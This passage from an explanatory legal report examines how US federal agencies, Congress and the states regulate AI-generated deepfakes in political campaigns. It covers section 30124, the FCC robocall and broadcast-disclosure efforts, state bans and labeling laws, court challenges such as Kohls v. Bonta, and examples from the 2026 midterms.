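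The FEC does not appear to have published a reply. Its staff could have joined discussions with the other agencies, but the FEC lacked a quorum, so it could not have adopted any new policy in response.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

In 2024 Cooksey argued that campaigns were using too little AI to justify a rule. By 2026 that was no longer true. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, kept the best running count. Its directors published their figures in early October in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout, Fowler and Franz, 2026). By October 11 the project had counted 220 ads and $137 million in spending, according to *'Want some crack?'* (Raw Story, 2026), which attributed the surge in AI-made attack ads to Republicans and their allies.

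These totals cover AI-generated ads in general, not just deepfakes. They can include ads that don't misrepresent anyone, such as one with a computer-generated picture of a factory. They also don't separate spending by candidates, whom section 30124(a) covers, from spending by outside groups.

According to Ridout and colleagues, many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. The ads may still have named their sponsors, since an ad can carry a legal "paid for by" disclaimer without an AI label.

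A House race in Wisconsin shows how the statute would apply to a real video. In August 2026 Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Republican, posted an AI-generated clip on X in which a fake version of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to "every illegal alien". Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that Cooke had said nothing of the sort. Her lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter accusing him of a pattern of such videos, and he responded by posting an AI-generated duck that yelled "cease and desist".

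Two elements of subsection (a) are easy to meet, because Van Orden is a federal candidate and the words he attributed to Cooke were plainly meant to hurt her. Showing that he misrepresented himself as speaking for her is harder, because he posted the clip on his own account and its content closely resembles the LaRocco postcard, whose sponsors the commissioners cleared of fraud. Van Orden could also argue that the clip was an obvious joke, since no real candidate would announce a plan to profit from corruption.

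Cooke would have a better argument if the clip had spread without Van Orden's name. People often copy videos between platforms, and someone who saw only the copy might not know who made it. She would still have to show that Van Orden intended to deceive viewers about the source, which would be difficult if he had openly posted the original.

In the Texas Senate race, the Republican nominee, Ken Paxton, ran a realistic ad that combined real and inaccurate statements by his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. The real statements make the false ones more believable, so a parody defense would be weaker than Van Orden's. But if the ad clearly identified Paxton's campaign as its sponsor, the FEC's precedents would probably protect it too. In both races, the fake could cause harm even if everyone knew who published it.

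An ad in Louisiana's Republican Senate primary showed a candidate busing undocumented immigrants to polling places. Section 30124 fits a scene like this even less well, because the sponsor depicts a candidate doing something without claiming to speak or act on the candidate's behalf.

### Bills in Congress

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would cover both the content of deepfakes and the outside groups that section 30124(a) leaves out. Cooksey described an earlier Senate version as a ban on "any person" knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video to influence a federal election or raise money. A truthful disclaimer about who paid for a video would not affect whether the video was deceptive.

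Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the current House version in September 2025. Legisletter's *H.R. 5272* (2026) explains that enforcement would rely heavily on lawsuits by candidates targeted by deepfakes, who could ask a judge to stop the distribution. A candidate could therefore act without waiting for four FEC commissioners to agree. The bill went to the House Administration Committee the day it was introduced and had gone no further by April 2026. The Congressional Research Service has warned that bans on AI-generated ads, and even new disclaimer requirements, might raise First Amendment concerns.

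The AI Ads Act would amend section 30124 directly. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced it in July 2026, IANS (2026) reported in *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads*. A previous version, in AGORA's *AI Ads Act*, would extend subsection (a) from candidates to everyone. It would also remove the "damaging" requirement that had protected LaMalfa's campaign, and it would cover fictitious organizations, such as the "Orange County Democrats", which FEC staff could not find.

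Under that version, a violator would still have to "fraudulently misrepresent himself" as speaking or acting for someone else. Super PACs would come under the law, but they could make the same defense that candidates make now, that they had put their own names on the ad. IANS describes the 2026 bill as aimed at the fraudulent use of candidates' likenesses or voices to misrepresent their positions. Wording to that effect would cover a deepfake ad that names its sponsor, which the earlier text probably would not.

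Other members of Congress have focused on deception about voting itself. Senator Jeff Merkley's FAIR Elections Act would ban false AI-generated content meant to stop people from voting, such as a fake announcement of the wrong election date. It would also ban deepfakes of election officials and workers. His office's *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026) lists no general ban on deepfakes of candidates, so a video like Van Orden's would probably remain legal under the act.

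A bill to require AI labels on certain political ads got further in the previous Congress. The Senate Rules Committee approved an amended version in May 2024, but it never became law. Walker reported that, as of October 2026, Congress still had not set a federal standard for AI deepfakes in campaigns. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills it has not passed by then will lapse.

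## What the FCC and the states did

Congress has passed none of these bills, so most of the new law on campaign deepfakes has come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the states. The FCC, which regulates broadcasting, cable and telephone calls, ruled in 2024 that the robocall law covers AI voices, but it never finished a rule on broadcast ads. About 31 states now regulate election deepfakes, and some of their laws cover the outside groups and openly sponsored fakes that section 30124 does not cover. But a federal judge has struck down two of California's laws, and how far state laws apply to ads for federal office remains unsettled.

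### The Biden robocall

The fake Joe Biden robocalls of January 2024 reached thousands of New Hampshire voters. The message suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI.

The FCC relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts calls made with "an artificial or prerecorded voice". It sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company that had originated the calls, according to *FCC* (2024), a summary by the law firm Cooley. In February the commissioners unanimously adopted a ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which classed AI-generated voices as "artificial". A caller may still use an AI voice under the same restrictions as a recording, as the law-firm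 alert *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) notes. The main restriction is that the caller usually needs prior consent to call a cellphone. The FCC therefore overstated the result when it announced that it had made calls with AI-generated voices illegal.

This makes a robocall case much easier to prove than a case under section 30124. The FCC doesn't have to show that the caller worked for a candidate, meant to deceive anyone or damaged a campaign. In 2020 two conservative hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent robocalls to majority-Black areas falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest. They used no AI and didn't need to pose as a candidate, but they were still fined about $5.1 million under the robocall law, according to the Associated Press' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

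The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, because the calls displayed the phone number of a former state Democratic Party leader. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer also faced civil damages. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. His lawyer had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it. The Institute for Free Speech had raised much the same point with the FEC. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether the lawyer's argument decided the case.

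The consent requirement has a large gap because it doesn't cover automated political calls to landlines. In 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to waive the requirement for political calls to cellphones as well, including calls with AI voices. Under the proposal, callers would have to let people opt out and could call each person at most three times in 30 days. The group argued that the waiver would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate.

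Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, told the Associated Press that the result would be "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said the waiver could weaken a major deterrent to bad actors. Laws against voter intimidation and deception would still apply, but Kramer's acquittal suggests such laws can be hard to enforce. The request was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterms, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

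### The plan for broadcast ads

The FCC's power over broadcasting comes from licensing stations, which must serve the public interest and keep public files on the political ads they sell. In May 2024 its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced a plan to make stations disclose AI content in political ads. Fortune (2024) traced the FCC's authority over such ads to the 2002 campaign finance law. The commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines in July to propose the rule, according to CommLawCenter's *FCC Attempts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Political Advertising*.

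Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), a station selling airtime would ask the buyer whether the ad contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would have to announce, just before or during the ad: "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." A television station could instead show similar words on screen for at least four seconds. The station would also put a notice in its online political file. The same duties would apply to cable and satellite companies for programming they control.

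The rule would have covered issue ads and ads for federal and state candidates, so a super PAC's deepfake would have needed the announcement too. But the FCC proposed no duty for the super PAC. A station would meet its obligation by making "a simple inquiry" of the ad's buyer. The FCC left open what should happen if the buyer did not answer, or if someone else credibly told the station that the buyer had lied.

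The FCC proposed labeling AI-generated content in political ads, not banning it, and the label would not have told viewers whether an ad was deceptive. The proposed definition covered any image, audio or video "generated using computational technology" that depicts a person, an event or a situation, so a computer-drawn factory might have needed the same announcement as a fabricated confession. Viewers who often heard the announcement over harmless pictures could easily have learned to ignore it. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) complained that even supporters of the plan could not agree on a definition, according to TV Technology's *NAB Tells FCC Its Plan for Political AI Disclosure Can’t Stand*.

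The plan did not cover online ads because the FCC does not license websites or streaming services. S&P Global (2024) reported that Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who dissented, said the agency was "legally powerless" to write a uniform rule. The same ad would carry an announcement on television but not on YouTube. The NAB and the Motion Picture Association warned that advertisers might move their money to platforms without the requirement. The plan would not have covered Van Orden's fake video of Rebecca Cooke, which he posted on X.

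FEC leaders responded to the plan before the FCC voted on it. On June 3, 2024, Cooksey wrote to Rosenworcel that it would infringe on the FEC's jurisdiction and could cause confusion before the general election. Three days later Weintraub, then the FEC's vice chair, wrote that the FCC could contribute its expertise in telecommunications, according to the Congressional Research Service. Cooksey's objection is in tension with his position that August, when he proposed refusing Public Citizen's petition because the FEC lacked authority over the matter. He could answer that Congress had given the power to neither agency. The FCC described its plan as a complement to the petition, and the overlap was indeed small, since the plan would have required stations to label ads and the petition would have penalized candidates for fraud.

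Carr called the plan an "eleventh hour" attempt, backed by the Democratic National Committee, to control political speech. In October 2024 he predicted that there would be no rule before the election (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*). The FCC never adopted the rule, and President Trump made Carr chairman after the election. The FCC does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but that matters little while Carr, its leading opponent, sets the agenda.

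Section 315 of the Communications Act, an older rule, forbids stations to edit a candidate's ad or reject it for its content, except in extreme cases, as Broadcast Law Blog explains. In return, stations are not liable for candidates' ads. They may refuse ads from outside groups, and can face defamation claims if they run them. A candidate can therefore press a station to drop a super PAC's deepfake, even though section 30124 does not cover it, but the station generally cannot drop a deepfake in an opposing candidate's own ad.

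### Bans and labels in the states

When the FCC published its plan in August 2024, it counted eleven states with laws on deepfakes in campaign communications. By October 2026 about 31 states had such laws, and at least 28 of them required disclosure of AI-generated content, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures that Walker cited.

A few of the state laws ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates, usually for a set period before an election, while most allow them if they carry a label. Lawyers sometimes classify the same state differently. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as banning deepfakes whether or not they carry a label, but Dickinson Wright's *AI in Political Advertising* lists Minnesota and Oregon among the states that require disclaimers.

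Minnesota's law is better described as a ban because it applies "with or without disclosure", in the words of WashU Law's *Political Media*. It prohibits circulating a deepfake of a candidate without the candidate's consent if the purpose is to injure the candidate or influence an election. The distributor must know that the item is a deepfake or recklessly disregard the possibility. The statute has no express exception for satire, but it covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and the attorney general, local prosecutors, the person depicted and an injured candidate can ask a court to stop the distribution.

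Delaware prohibits distributing altered media within 90 days of an election in order to deceive voters or harm a candidate, unless the media carries a clear disclosure or the candidate has consented. Satire and parody are exempt only if they carry the disclosure, according to the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024). Several states with such laws also let candidates sue over deceptive depictions of themselves.

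California has a narrower label law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Colorado and Washington require a label in a file's metadata as well as one that viewers can see, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, another law firm's guide.

Unlike section 30124, both designs cover the content of the message as well as the identity of the person behind it. In the hypothetical video, Jones's campaign, under its own name, shows Smith promising to abolish Social Security. The "paid for by" disclaimer probably protects Jones under section 30124, but it would be no defense in Minnesota, and in Delaware Jones would need a second label stating that the footage was fake. Both states would treat a super PAC that ran the video the same way.

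The time limits also leave gaps. Most states with a time limit use 90 days, but Texas uses 30. In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint over AI-made ads by the incumbent, Dan Patrick. The ads showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Walker reported that Goodwin wanted the 30 days counted back from the start of early voting, not from Election Day. Her reading fits the law's purpose, because a fake can mislead early voters too. Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" but took the ads down.

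Stations and websites cannot always tell whether an ad is a deepfake, so most of these laws limit their liability. Some hold a company liable only if it knew the ad was a deepfake, and others exempt any company that was paid to carry the ad. Most of the states also exempt broadcasters that federal law bars from rejecting candidates' ads, according to Broadcast Law Blog.

### Michigan's law in use

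In June 2026 Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, posted an AI-generated ad in which he drove a tractor toward a fallen Gretchen Whitmer, the Democratic governor. At the end, a fake version of Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, said that Michigan law required her to disclose that AI had generated the video, and added that the video "depicts speech and conduct that did not occur". *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026) described the ad as one of several testing the law.

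Nesbitt appears to have made the disclosure the law requires, and he used it to mock the state's chief law enforcement officer. It was hard to miss, unlike the small "AI Generated" line in the corner of a convincing ad against James Talarico that Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* examined in March. But the label left the attack intact. Another Republican, Perry Johnson, published a six-minute online ad with an AI-generated scene in which he dodged punches from his rival John James. Few viewers would mistake such scenes for news footage. A label adds little to an ad like that and is most useful on understated, realistic ads like the one about Talarico.

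By mid-July, AI-generated ads in Michigan had led to only one campaign finance complaint. Campaigns may have been complying, or few people may have thought a complaint worth the trouble. The national evidence favors the second explanation. In September, Goldin (2026) reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that state laws had not stopped campaigns from running AI ads without disclosure. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democratic legislator who sponsored Michigan's law, told Hermani that the technology was moving so fast that the state had to guard against misuse.

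### The court rulings

The main challenge to California's laws came from Christopher Kohls, who made a parody ad in which an AI-cloned Kamala Harris mocked herself. One of the laws, AB 2839, banned the malicious distribution of materially deceptive election content and let anyone who received it sue. It allowed parody only with a label, in text so large that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video.

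In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny, as Cooksey had predicted a court would do to an FEC rule, and found that California had less restrictive options, such as answering false speech with more speech or relying on defamation law. The ruling is a bad sign for Delaware's treatment of satire, which also depends on a label. It is less of a threat to the rule Public Citizen wanted, because that rule would have covered only candidates and their agents who set out to deceive.

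Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He relied on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. His reasoning makes it difficult for states to force platforms to take down deepfakes, though states can still pursue the people who make them.

AB 2355, the labeling law for committees, has fared better. In August 2026 Adam Silver, who chairs the California agency that enforces it, told Greenwood (2026) in *Q&A* that its rules were a "good middle ground". He also acknowledged research by the political consultants' association which found that an AI disclaimer changes how some voters interpret an ad, making the label "an intermediary" between the campaign and the voter. Opponents could use that finding in a First Amendment challenge, but a short label on paid ads from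 committees is much easier to defend than a ban that any viewer can enforce.

Kohls also sued over Minnesota's ban, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case went on, because Kohls labeled his videos as parody, so the ban probably did not apply to them, and Franson had waited too long to sue. The decision had little to do with free speech. X, Elon Musk's social media company, sued that April under the First Amendment and Section 230. The ban was still law in March 2026. It is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than a law requiring labels, since labeling a deepfake honestly does not make it legal, though the ban's requirements of knowledge and realism may help the state defend it.

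### State laws and federal races

These state laws may not bind candidates for Congress, because the Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office". FEC regulations apply that clause to matters such as contribution limits and the reporting of campaign money, but leave states free to punish voting fraud and similar offenses. A ban on deceiving voters with a deepfake looks more like one of those state fraud laws. An AI label requirement is harder to classify because it resembles the "paid for by" disclaimers that federal law already requires of federal candidates. Without a quorum, the FEC cannot issue an advisory opinion to help settle the question.

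The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to stop states from regulating AI in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order did not single out election deepfakes, and a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. Congress could override state laws with a broadly worded act, which would remove the only American laws that directly address fake footage of a candidate in ads that openly name their sponsor.

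Michigan may have to face the question of federal races first. The single complaint Hermani counted is probably the June complaint about Michigan Values PAC's ad against Bridget Brink. If so, Michigan's first complaint over AI-generated ads concerned a federal race, where the state's authority is least certain.
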